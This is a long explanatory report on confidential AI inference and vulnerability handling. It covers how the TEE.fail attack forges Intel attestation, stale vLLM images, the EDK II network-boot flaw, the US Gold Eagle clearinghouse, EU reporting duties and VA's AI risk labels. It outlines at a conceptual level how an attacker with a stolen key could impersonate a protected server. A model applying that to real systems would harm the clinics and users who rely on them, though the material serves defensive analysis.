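TEE.fail broke the evidence that connects an Nvidia GPU to a particular protected machine, without breaking the GPU's encryption. A genuine GPU can still sign an accurate report about itself, but the client can no longer tell whether that GPU is handling its request.

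Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this by forging the Intel evidence and presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's confidential-computing check while running the work without any protection. They attacked two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. Both were built on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software inside TDX.

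TEE.fail did not target OpenPcc, but a similar attack would probably defeat its client. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could forge a report containing the approved software measurements and a hash of the attacker's own public key, which the client would mistake for the server's key. The attacker could add a report from a genuine H100 elsewhere. Intel's service would accept the forged report's signature and issue a token, and the clinic would encrypt the patient's letter with the attacker's key.

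The attacker could buy a machine, steal its key at home and use the key to sign evidence on any computer, without touching the provider's server. They would still have to receive the clinic's traffic. A dishonest provider already receives it, but an outsider would first have to redirect it. Guards at a data centre protect the machines inside, but they cannot prevent this attack because the attacker can produce convincing evidence on a machine somewhere else.

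### Physical attacks and promises about the operator

Intel replied on 28 October 2025 that such physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published that day, gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. The stated scope also affects whether the attack formally counts as a vulnerability, as in the dispute over Ray.

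The chip makers' position is consistent with their documentation, which makes the data centre responsible for physical security. The conflict arises when someone sells a service built on these chips as protection from the operator, because "operator" can mean people with very different access.

| Whom the clinic distrusts | Can they normally open the server? | Does the chip makers' stated protection cover them? |
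|---|---|---|
| An administrator working remotely | No | Yes |
| An intruder with the administrator's password | No | Yes |
| A provider that rents machines from a large cloud company | No | Yes, if the cloud company guards the machines |
| A provider with its own server room | Yes | No |
| The cloud company's technicians | Yes | No |

The claim that the provider cannot read the data is still fairly credible when the service runs on rented machines, although the clinic has to trust the cloud company's physical security. TEE.fail advises, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." The claim is much too strong when the provider owns its servers.

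The exclusion matters most in blockchain networks that anyone can join with a machine that passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator of BuilderNet, which helps assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions, could extract secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. They also obtained a master key shared by the whole of Secret, a network for private contracts, from one of its nodes. A confidential AI service that recruited servers from strangers would have the same problem.

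Some advice to buyers overlooks the exclusion. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats a claim by the digital-asset custodian Vaultody that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access. It lists Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV among the available products, and TEE.fail contradicts the claim for both. RAND attributes the wording to Vaultody and may have published it before the attack, but a reader could easily take the claim as RAND's own assessment.

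### Checking who holds the machine

A software update cannot repair the encryption itself. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption engine in current processors through microcode, the low-level instructions a chip maker can update after sale. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026. Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

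Several projects therefore try to verify which organisation holds a machine. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a certificate that names a particular machine. The client checks whether the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the hardware's evidence. AMD offers cloud companies an attestation key that ties a report to the company, though it does not seem to be available to every organisation.

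Sakurai's TEE Anchor, which covers chips from Intel, AMD and Arm, does much the same as Intel's scheme. It added about 5.2 milliseconds to verification on TDX, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to answer. The Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available.

This check would help even after a key theft. The chip maker's certificate binds each attestation key to one processor, so a key from an attacker's own machine would carry the wrong identifier. That would protect the clinic from a machine posing as a server in Google's data centre. It would not stop an organisation from attacking its own machines, a threat Sakurai leaves out of scope. If a provider owns the servers and signs the endorsements, the clinic must again trust the provider.

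Requiring evidence from a second company can also help. Under Apple's two-vendor rule for Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, a stolen Intel key should not be enough to impersonate a server. This works only if the client can tell that both pieces of evidence came from the same machine, a connection that failed in the dstack demonstration.

### Recovering from a flaw that firmware can fix

Chip makers have an established way to recover from flaws in firmware or microcode. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe such a flaw in AMD processors, announced in February 2025. Someone with full administrative control of the physical machine, the attacker confidential computing is meant to exclude, could read or alter a confidential virtual machine. Google fixed the flaw on its servers.

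Recovery of the trusted computing base (TCB) generally works like this:

1. The chip maker releases new firmware with a higher TCB version number.
2. The operator installs it and restarts the machine. The processor derives a new attestation key tied to the new version, which the old firmware cannot obtain.
3. The chip maker certifies the new key and marks earlier versions as out of date. It can also revoke keys that it knows somebody has stolen.
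4. Clients raise the minimum version they accept and reject evidence from older ones.

Without the last step, the others give the client little protection. A dishonest operator can leave the old firmware in place, and OpenPcc's client tolerates missing updates, so it would still accept the processor. The clinic could instead give the provider perhaps two weeks to update before the clinic's software stops sending letters.

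TCB recovery works poorly against TEE.fail. An update would replace a stolen key, but the attacker could use the same interposer to steal the new one. Revocation requires somebody to notice the theft and report it, but the attack leaves the machine's status unchanged. Sakurai also warns that the chip maker may take time to act on a report. An organisation that runs its own list of endorsed machines can remove a compromised machine faster.

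New keys also cannot protect encrypted requests that an attacker has already recorded. Chuang and colleagues extracted the private key that a Secret Network node used for key agreement directly from protected memory, without needing the attestation key. A similar theft from an OpenPcc server would probably expose any requests the attacker had recorded since the server last restarted.

Physical attacks are only part of the problem. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracts model weights by studying ciphertext, and TDXRay, which reportedly reconstructs language-model prompts from encrypted virtual machines. The blog describes TDXRay too briefly to show how practical it is, but a clinic should not assume that a locked building protects its data from every attack.

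### A patched server and an old one that still attests

The inference engine has to be updated separately from the chip. Suppose the provider's protected image has prompt embeddings enabled and contains a vLLM release with the array-checking flaw that version 0.26.0 fixed. The provider builds a new image with the corrected engine, which changes the image's measurement from 3a9f to c41d.

The old image still works, and an uncompromised processor will still sign correct evidence that it is running 3a9f. Intel has no reason to revoke the processor's key, because the fault is in vLLM. The clinic's software therefore has to reject 3a9f itself.

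The table shows four servers after the update. The numbers are invented, and TCB version 8 is the first with the current processor fixes.

| Server | TCB version in the evidence | Software measurement in the evidence | Valid signature? | Should the clinic send a letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | c41d | Yes | Yes |
| B | 8 | 3a9f | Yes | No, its vLLM has a known flaw |
| C | 7 | c41d | Yes | No, its processor lacks a security fix |
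| D | 8, forged with a stolen key | c41d, also forged | Yes | No, but these checks cannot reveal the problem |

A dishonest administrator can restart Server B with the old image and then send it a malformed request as an ordinary customer. If the request runs code inside the protected machine, that code may be able to read other customers' letters, even though the attestation would be accurate throughout.

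A public log does not solve this by itself. The log has to keep the entry for 3a9f so that nobody can hide what the provider once ran. A client that accepts any measurement in the log will therefore keep accepting the flawed version. The client also needs a signed list of withdrawn measurements or a minimum software version, and a way to detect an old copy of that list.

Withdrawing 3a9f too early could cause an outage. If the provider has updated only 10 of its 40 servers, the clinic's software will reject the other 30, and the 10 updated servers may be unable to handle all the requests. Keeping both values valid for a short time avoids an outage but lets an attacker exploit the flaw during that time. If the flaw is serious, the clinic might reasonably accept slower summaries for a day instead.

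### CVE-2026-97631 and the firmware inside the measurement

The firmware that starts a protected machine can also have flaws. One is CVE-2026-97631, the EDK II flaw whose embargo failed in October 2026. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes-Mitra of Google discovered it, and TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

When a machine starts over a network, EDK II copies each error message it receives into a 504-byte buffer. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026) explains that the code checks the length incorrectly, so a longer message overwrites neighbouring memory, which can stop the machine from starting. An attacker who knows the exact firmware build may also be able to run code. According to 24-ore's *Defekt kritik në firmware-in UEFI lejon ekzekutimin e kodit*, the overflow happens before Secure Boot or measured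 boot has checked any part of the operating system.

The firmware's own measurement would still be correct, because the hash describes the file the machine loaded, and the message changes the firmware's working memory after startup has begun. If the firmware also measures the next program, the attacker's code could report the hash of an approved Linux kernel and start a different one. TecnoAndroid's *UEFI, falla da 9,5 su 10 in TianoCore EDK II* likewise says that code run through the flaw can bypass attestation.

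It is not known whether any confidential virtual machine can be exploited through this flaw. The press accounts concentrate on physical servers, but virtual machines often start with EDK II too, which is a good reason to check them. Red Hat's *RHSA-2024:1722* (2024) describes its EDK II package as firmware for machines that run under QEMU and KVM, the usual Linux virtualisation tools, and fixes an earlier buffer overflow in the package's network code.

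A confidential virtual machine would be exposed only if its firmware included the flawed network-boot driver and the machine used it. Hackaday reports that physical machines that start from local disks are safe from this attack, and a virtual machine that starts only from a disk image should be too. TecnoAndroid lists as a limit on the flaw that an attacker needs some control of the local network. But the operator of a virtual machine usually controls its virtual network, so the operator would be unusually well placed to attack a machine that starts over the network.

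TDX is meant to protect a virtual machine from hostile software on the host, so an attacker who takes over the physical server's firmware should gain little more than a dishonest administrator already has. But Anthropic's proposed design uses a trusted platform module (TPM) to measure the server's startup, so the key server also depends on that firmware being trustworthy. HD Moore, a security researcher at Dragos, told reporters that an attacker could take control while the startup process still had access to the TPM, and might defeat disk encryption. In a design like Anthropic's, a similar attack might cause the key server to release the key to a model's weights if the physical server started over a network.

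Earlier flaws also show that attested firmware can be exploitable. AlmaLinux's *ALSA-2024:2264* (2024) fixes buffer overflows in two EDK II functions that measure software during startup. TianoCore's *CVE-2025-2296* (2025) describes how an unverified kernel can bypass Secure Boot when the firmware starts it directly.

Intel told Ars Technica that it knew of no affected commercial product that it still supports, and Arm said the flaw did not directly apply to its products. Neither statement covers the firmware a cloud provider chooses for its virtual machines. 24-ore reports no evidence of attacks so far.

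TianoCore merged the fix on 15 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Une faille critique vieille de 16 ans menace des serveurs*. Firmware suppliers and server makers still have to adapt it for physical machines, which could take months. A provider can usually replace a virtual machine's firmware much sooner, because it is an ordinary file on the host.

TecnoAndroid notes that the repair requires no revocation, which makes it simpler than the repairs for some earlier startup flaws. That is true of Secure Boot keys, but in a confidential service the corrected firmware would have a new measurement, and clients would have to stop accepting the old one. The clinic should ask its provider whether the protected machine's firmware can boot over a network at all. If the service doesn't need that feature, the provider can build the firmware without it.

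## Gold Eagle: the US government's intake of AI-found vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a flaw in vLLM can report it to a small team through a private form. Reports are harder to manage when many companies use AI models to search the same code for flaws, or when one flaw affects nearly every maker of a type of product, as in the EDK II case. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. It collects vulnerability reports from many finders, sorts them and passes them to people who can arrange a fix.

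### An executive order without a budget

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse's creation on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to set it up with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who would take part voluntarily. The Treasury had to consult CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president. The clearinghouse is supposed to find and confirm vulnerabilities, set priorities for repairs, help distribute patches and keep participants from duplicating each other's scans.

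Open-source maintainers will have to do many of those repairs, but the order does not name them among the collaborators. The White House (2026) mentioned "open-source software partners" when it announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. Officials declined to say who the partners were, according to Hadas Gold's CNN article *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is involved in Gold Eagle and that its members can apply to join directly.

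The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that agencies have to rely on existing funds and that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

In July the White House said Gold Eagle was already taking in vulnerabilities. CISA and the Treasury announced the intake software only in mid-August, so the first reports presumably went through an earlier version or a partly manual process.

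### From a report to a case

CISA already had a system for coordinated disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center runs the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where finders, software makers and coordinators can discuss a reported flaw. It replaced an email-based process in 2020, according to the National Law Review, and accepts some reports anonymously.

Gold Eagle handles reports before they reach VINCE. Its software takes in AI-enabled reports, validates them and removes duplicates, according to CISA's description in ExecutiveGov. Each report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE. However, a spokesman for Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the parent of the CERT Coordination Center, told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in the reports and use AI to rank them. The order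 of steps is the same in both accounts, but outsiders cannot easily tell which system holds a report before it becomes a case.

Suppose four organisations use AI models to examine the same inference engine, and each sends Gold Eagle a report. The reports below are invented, but A and C describe flaws similar to two of those in vLLM.

| Report | What the finder describes | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
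| A, from a bank | A malformed array crashes the engine; a working test is attached | Open a case |
| B, from a cloud company | The same function writes data outside the array; a different test is attached | Merge with A and keep both tests |
| C, from a utility | Two arrays sent together get past the engine's check and crash it | Open a second case |
| D, from a software company | A function might overflow, but the engine has no function of that name | Reject |

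Because the finders used AI, they would send these reports to Gold Eagle. CISA tells finders to keep using VINCE directly for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. An organisation under attack should use the existing incident-reporting channels.

To validate report A, a person or program has to run the bank's test on the right version of the engine with the right settings. The agencies have published little about how they do this. Jay Gazlay, who leads vulnerability management at CISA, said in October that an AI-powered front end would help sort submissions and pick out those that deserved a closer look. He also said he needed to see proof before telling anyone to act, so a report with a working test should have a better chance.

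Duplicate reports are hard to identify from their descriptions alone. Reports A and B describe the same mistake in different words, so the maintainers should receive them together. Report C describes a different mistake in the same feature that causes a similar crash, so a program that compared only the descriptions might treat it as a duplicate of A. The maintainers would then fix A and might never hear about C. One way to avoid this is to run C's test on a copy of the engine that already has the fix for A. If the engine still crashes, there is a second flaw.

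Even a valid report may not lead to coordinated disclosure. The SEI spokesman said VINCE would deliver reports to the CERT Coordination Center for "potential" coordinated disclosure, and the National Law Review says Gold Eagle passes on only selected findings. If the center takes the case, it contacts the maintainers, and the usual process of private discussion, repair and publication begins.

### What maintainers and users might gain

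Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary. The executive order gives the clearinghouse no power over software makers, so it cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and maintainers can leave a VINCE case unanswered, as they can an email.

At the launch, an official told reporters that a team of industry and government engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" vulnerabilities. He did not say how many engineers, and the order does not provide paid time for maintainers. An outside engineer can write a patch for vLLM, but its maintainers still have to approve and release it. The patch could save them days if it is good and includes a test, but a poor one would add to their work.

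Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch disagreed about which of Gold Eagle's tasks were worthwhile. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, doubted that Gold Eagle could prevent much duplicate scanning, because coordination works only on "the people inside the tent" and researchers elsewhere will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought coordinating the government's own scans was a more realistic aim.

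Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thought the concern about validation was out of date because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Similarly, by 2026 open-source maintainers were struggling more with plausible reports and duplicates than with obvious rubbish. Merging a dozen copies of one report would therefore probably help them more than rejecting reports like D. But merging helps only if finders report to Gold Eagle, and Lorenc expects most people to report to the maintainers first.

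The idea with the most support was to publicise patches and advise on which ones to install first. The government knows something about which industries foreign states and criminals are targeting, and individual maintainers usually don't. The government could also tell users about unofficial patches for versions that a project no longer supports. If the clinic's supplier depended on an old release of PyTorch and another company had written a fix for it, the supplier might learn of the fix only through a notice from Gold Eagle.

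Mandiant, a security company, said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. Until a patch exists, a clearinghouse can only suggest a temporary defence, such as turning off the affected feature, and press the developers to work faster.

Some critics think the government should have spent its effort elsewhere. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, argued that the private sector was already doing this work well and that Congress had given the public role to CISA, which the administration had since cut back. He would restaff CISA instead. IBM and Red Hat have started a coordination project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation has started Akrites, and Chainguard has started Athena. Stamos and Lorenc work for companies with a commercial interest in this field, but Noah Ringler, a former government official, also questioned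 the need for a separate clearinghouse.

CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private vulnerability management and does not replace it. This does not explain how the projects will avoid contacting the same maintainers about the same flaw. Lorenc expects them to settle on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

### Who keeps the unpatched findings

A list of confirmed flaws with working tests and no patches would be very useful to an attacker. Moussouris called it a "juicy target", because an intruder could break into one system instead of more than a thousand projects and companies. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about sensitive data collected under the order.

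Carnegie Mellon's SEI holds the cases in VINCE and helped the government build the intake platform. SEI is a federally funded research and development center, an independent organisation that works mainly for the government. According to the National Law Review, such centers must avoid conflicts of interest and generally cannot compete with private companies. Software makers can therefore worry less that SEI will use their unpatched flaws to sell a rival product, though these rules don't protect the cases from hackers.

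Officials knew of the risk at the launch. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that they were still creating a system to distribute findings to participants without leaks. The government had then published no guidance on the confidentiality of submissions or on whether regulators could use them. Wiley Rein's September alert still advised companies to assess the terms of participation and look for contractual protection if the law did not cover them.

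Any recipient of a warning could leak it, so it would be safer to send most participants only the patch and a short note on its urgency, and to give details of the flaw only to people who need them to write or test the fix. The water utilities would then know what to install without receiving details an attacker could use.

Participants also have to trust the agencies. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence, and undisclosed flaws can help it do that. The order gives the NSA a consulting role but doesn't specify whether it may use a reported flaw before the maintainers have fixed it. A finder who is uneasy about this can report directly to the project.

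The Treasury's leadership of the clearinghouse is another reason for caution. Large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws, which may explain why the administration chose the Treasury. Moussouris argued that researchers and maintainers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have working relationships with CISA, but have no such history with the Treasury. CISA said in its fact sheet that it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

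Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that in November the Treasury took some systems offline at its financial crimes bureau after an intruder gained access to a limited subset of them. The incident makes the objection about a central target harder to dismiss, although the article does not connect the intrusion to Gold Eagle and the Treasury does not run VINCE.

### Legal protection in short extensions

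A company that tells the government or its competitors about a flaw may worry about lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces those risks by protecting companies that share cyber threat indicators (information about threats and weaknesses) and defensive measures (which can include fixes). People often call the law CISA 2015, but it is separate from the agency called CISA.

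A White House official said at the launch that this law made Gold Eagle possible and that without its renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The law's protections were then due to expire on 30 September 2026, but a temporary funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

The law already lapsed once, when its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) traces the deadlock to Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants any long renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

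The harm so far seems smaller than the official's warning suggested. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He is better placed to judge the effect on his members, who had already agreed to share, than on newcomers. Gold Eagle depends heavily on newcomers, and a protection that may end within weeks gives them little reason to share.

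The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress on 1 November to keep this provision, and that the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the bill. In early December, Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that lawmakers increasingly feared the defence bill would fail for the first time in decades. Congress was also negotiating another temporary funding bill, which could include another short extension of the law, as earlier funding bills did. Paul will lose his chairmanship when Republicans give up control of the Senate in January, so a longer renewal may then be easier.

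### Hundreds of thousands of cases

Gazlay said on 28 October that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. That is at least twice the 100,000 CVE records VulnCheck counted for all software in 2026. Many of the cases will presumably be duplicates or mistakes, but people still have to deal with any case the software cannot dismiss.

Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center did not have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the automated sorting:

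analysts needed = submissions × share left after sorting × hours per case ÷ hours an analyst works in a year

Suppose finders send 200,000 reports a year, each surviving case takes an analyst ten hours, and an analyst works 1,800 hours a year. If the software removes 95% of the reports, 10,000 cases remain and the center needs about 56 analysts. If it removes 99%, 2,000 cases remain and the center needs about 11. These inputs are invented, apart from the rough scale of the submissions. A stricter filter would save the center a great deal of money, but it would also be more likely to reject a genuine report or merge reports of two different flaws.

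There are few results to weigh against these concerns. The White House said in July that intake had begun, and Gazlay described preparations in October. Neither gave the number of reports received, the share confirmed or the number of flaws fixed, and the agencies do not seem to have published these figures by early December. Withholding some details is reasonable, since naming an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but monthly totals would give them very little useful information.

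The most useful figure would be the time between a finder's submission and a published fix, compared with the time for similar flaws reported directly to maintainers. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The number of submissions alone would be misleading, since it could rise because more companies trusted the system or because one company sent a thousand poor reports.

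Cybernews reports that Trump has dismissed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle in July, and replaced him with Kirsten Davies, a former security chief at Unilever.

### More flaws, and records that say less

If Gold Eagle works well, it will lead to more published vulnerabilities and more CVE records. Organisations need those records to be accurate, and the agencies that check them are already behind. In April NIST stopped trying to analyse every record in the National Vulnerability Database promptly, and even its highest annual output would cover only about 42% of the records VulnCheck counted in 2026.

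NIST attributed the change to the growing number of submissions, while Daniel attributed both it and a fall in the number of CISA alerts to lower staffing and funding. Both explanations can be true, but the remedies differ. More money would let NIST analyse more records, but AI could eventually find more flaws than even a larger staff could handle. The organisations that create the records would then have to supply better information from the start. NIST has asked for public comment on the database, so users can say which details are essential to them.

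Central analysis is not always more accurate. CISA assigned the disputed Ray flaw a weakness type that did not fit. The software's developers usually know more about the cause of a flaw, but they may want to play down its severity. If developers supplied the details and NIST checked a sample, NIST would catch some of the errors with much less work than a full review.

CISA published a framework for the quality of CVE records in September 2026. Critics complained that its measures lack targets. The complaint is fair, because a measure without a target gives nobody a clear reason to improve. If 70% of records listed the exact versions a flaw affected, for example, patch teams would not know whether CISA considered that a success or whether CNAs had to do better, and neither would the CNAs.

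Records can also meet targets and still be wrong. GitHub's entry for the Ray flaw would have passed a check for completeness because it listed an exact range of affected versions, but that range ended too early. CISA would need to test some records against the software. This is slower, so CISA would probably have to concentrate on widely used packages.

### Mandatory reporting in the European Union

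The European Union has chosen compulsion for part of this work. Its Cyber Resilience Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to report it in stages:

1. Within 24 hours, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it gives general information about the flaw, the attack and any steps users can take.
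3. Within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy, it sends a final report.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a shared platform. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market when the Act's other requirements begin.

The Act therefore covers a much smaller set of flaws than Gold Eagle, which also accepts flaws that nobody has exploited. Reports A and C from the earlier example would not trigger the European duty unless someone had used the flaws in an attack. But a manufacturer that knows of an exploited flaw must report it.

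Disputes like the one over Ray may end differently under the Act. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and does not mention the maker's security policy. A company that sold a product containing Ray might have had to report attacks like ShadowRay even though Anyscale rejected the CVE.

These duties don't apply to volunteers who contribute to a project without selling it. The Act places lighter duties on open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. The PyTorch Foundation would probably qualify as a steward.

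| | Gold Eagle participant | Manufacturer under the Act | Steward under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Voluntary | Mandatory for exploited vulnerabilities | Mandatory for exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that the steward helps develop the software |
| Repair | No duty to fix | Must fix vulnerabilities during the product's support period | Must have a policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of flaws |
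| Fines under the scheme | None | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

Most duties in the table, other than manufacturers' reporting, begin on 11 December 2027. Until then the European system, like the American one, will mostly collect information.

The European platform will also be a central target for attackers. A manufacturer may have to send its early warning long before it has a patch, so the platform will hold details of flaws that some attackers are already using and others have yet to discover. In exceptional cases, the Act lets the response team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries. That limits how many people see the details, but the platform still needs strong protection.

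The most helpful rule for maintainers may be one about components, which also starts in December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component of its product will have to tell whoever maintains the component and, if it has written a fix, share the relevant code or documentation. For example, a company that sold a product containing vLLM could no longer fix a flaw in its own copy without telling the project's volunteers.

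## An AI adviser in a public agency: which flaws get fixed first

A clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle can tell an agency that a flaw exists, but the agency still has to decide which of its systems to repair first. That choice is harder when staff rely on an AI system for medical or benefits decisions, because the system may do the most harm by giving bad advice when nobody is attacking it.

### Chat tools for veterans' doctors

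Most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, more than twice as many uses as in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, a label that brings extra safety duties. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides veterans with health care and disability benefits, reported 215 of the 445 but only about a tenth of all uses. VA's work is riskier than most, and it may also apply the label more readily than other agencies.

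In its benefits work, VA uses machine learning to gather evidence for claims and to fill in parts of draft memos about veterans' exposure to toxic chemicals. Writing a memo by hand could take 30 to 60 minutes. *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (Nextgov, 2026) quotes a VA spokesman as saying that the memo tool "does not make any decisions about the claims". However, a claims processor who reads a draft that omits an exposure may still reach the wrong decision. VA paid more than $195 billion in disability benefits to over 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 fiscal year. GAO, Congress's audit agency, warns that further automation could make errors or misuse difficult to detect, because it can be hard to see how an AI system reached its result.

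VA also gives its staff two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information, the department's own VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A doctor can paste in parts of a patient's record and ask for a summary or a draft note. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), studied this practice in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). In one application where staff shared useful prompts, 79 of the 135 prompts were clinical. VA had no way to measure how widely clinicians used the tools. At the time of the review, neither tool could search the web, so both worked from out-of-date knowledge. VA later reported that it had enabled web search in Copilot Chat.

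VA also had no way to mark AI-written notes. If a popular prompt made the tool leave out drug allergies, VA could correct the prompt but could not search its records for the notes that the old prompt had produced.

### What makes a use high-impact

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), defines a use of AI as high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect in areas that include civil rights and privacy; access to housing, jobs or government services; health and safety; and critical infrastructure. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including diagnosing and treating patients and deciding requests for critical federal benefits. An official who thinks a presumed use does not meet the definition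 must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

The label brings seven minimum duties.

| Duty | What it could mean for an AI adviser |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Staff try realistic cases with known answers, even if the vendor keeps the model secret |
| Impact assessment | The agency records the purpose, data, costs and possible harms, and someone who did not develop the system reviews them |
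| Monitoring | People look for errors and for changes in the system or in how staff use it |
| Training | Staff learn how to interpret the answers and when to doubt them |
| Human oversight | Someone can intervene, and where practicable the system has a fail-safe |
| Appeals | People can ask for a human review of a decision that harmed them, where appropriate |
| Feedback | Users and the public can report problems, where appropriate |

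Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were carrying out these duties. An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. The chief AI officer can waive a duty for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

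VA did not class either chat tool as high-impact. VA OIG reports that VA leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasised that users are responsible for checking the output. Yet VA did class Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact, a dedicated clinical documentation tool that does much the same job as the note-writing prompts.

VA's best argument rests on the words "principal basis", because a doctor who has examined a patient and then corrects a draft is relying mainly on her own judgement. But the same is true of a doctor who uses Ambient AI Scribe, so the argument does not justify treating the two tools differently. Human checking does not settle whether a use is high-impact either, since OMB allows agencies to class it that way whether or not a person oversees the decision. The comparison with a search engine is even weaker for summaries, because a search engine shows a doctor pages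 that she can judge separately, while a chat tool writes text that may go into the patient's record.

In January 2026, five months before the full review, VA OIG (2026) warned that VA's health service had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. VA then began working with the Defense Health Agency so that staff could report AI-related events through their existing patient safety system. The department's head of health care accepted all three of the inspector general's recommendations, one only "in principle". The inspector general's website lists all three as open.

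If a security team uses the AI inventory to decide which servers to repair first, Ambient AI Scribe will stand out because of its label, and the two chat tools may not. VA also applies the label to the chatbot on its public website, according to Air Force Times.

### Gazlay's advice to agencies

In the October talk where he discussed Gold Eagle, CISA's Jay Gazlay also told government technology staff that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". MeriTalk reports that he wanted agencies to start with internet-facing systems and with flaws that attackers had demonstrably exploited. He said a flaw in an internal system may need a different response from one that lets a stranger run code on an exposed server.

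An agency can follow this advice only if it knows what it owns. Gazlay therefore urged agencies to keep full inventories of their systems and to require software bills of materials from their suppliers.

VulnCheck's low count of exploited flaws supports his main point. But "safely" is a little too strong, because some attacks go unnoticed and an agency cannot know which ignored flaw attackers will use next.

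His other advice makes the distinction between internal and exposed systems less clear. He said attackers still mostly get in with methods they already know, and he recommended stronger identity controls, separate network segments and closer attention to data leaving critical systems. An intruder who has logged in with a stolen password may be able to reach an internal AI adviser as easily as an employee can. Keeping the adviser off the internet makes an attack less likely, but the agency should not treat it as unreachable.

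### Three findings and CISA's table

In this invented example, which does not describe VA's systems, a benefits agency runs the same AI gateway on two servers. One answers the public's questions about office opening hours. The other, on the internal network, runs an adviser for the nurses who assess disability claims. The adviser reads claimants' medical letters and answers questions about the claimants' conditions and medicines.

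The agency learns of three problems:

- **Public server:** a flaw in the gateway lets anyone who can reach the server run code on it.
- **Internal adviser:** it has the same gateway flaw.
- **Dose error:** when a nurse types "mcg", the abbreviation for micrograms, the adviser reliably reads it as milligrams and recommends a thousand times the right dose.

Anyone can download a working demonstration of each problem, and nobody has reported an attack.

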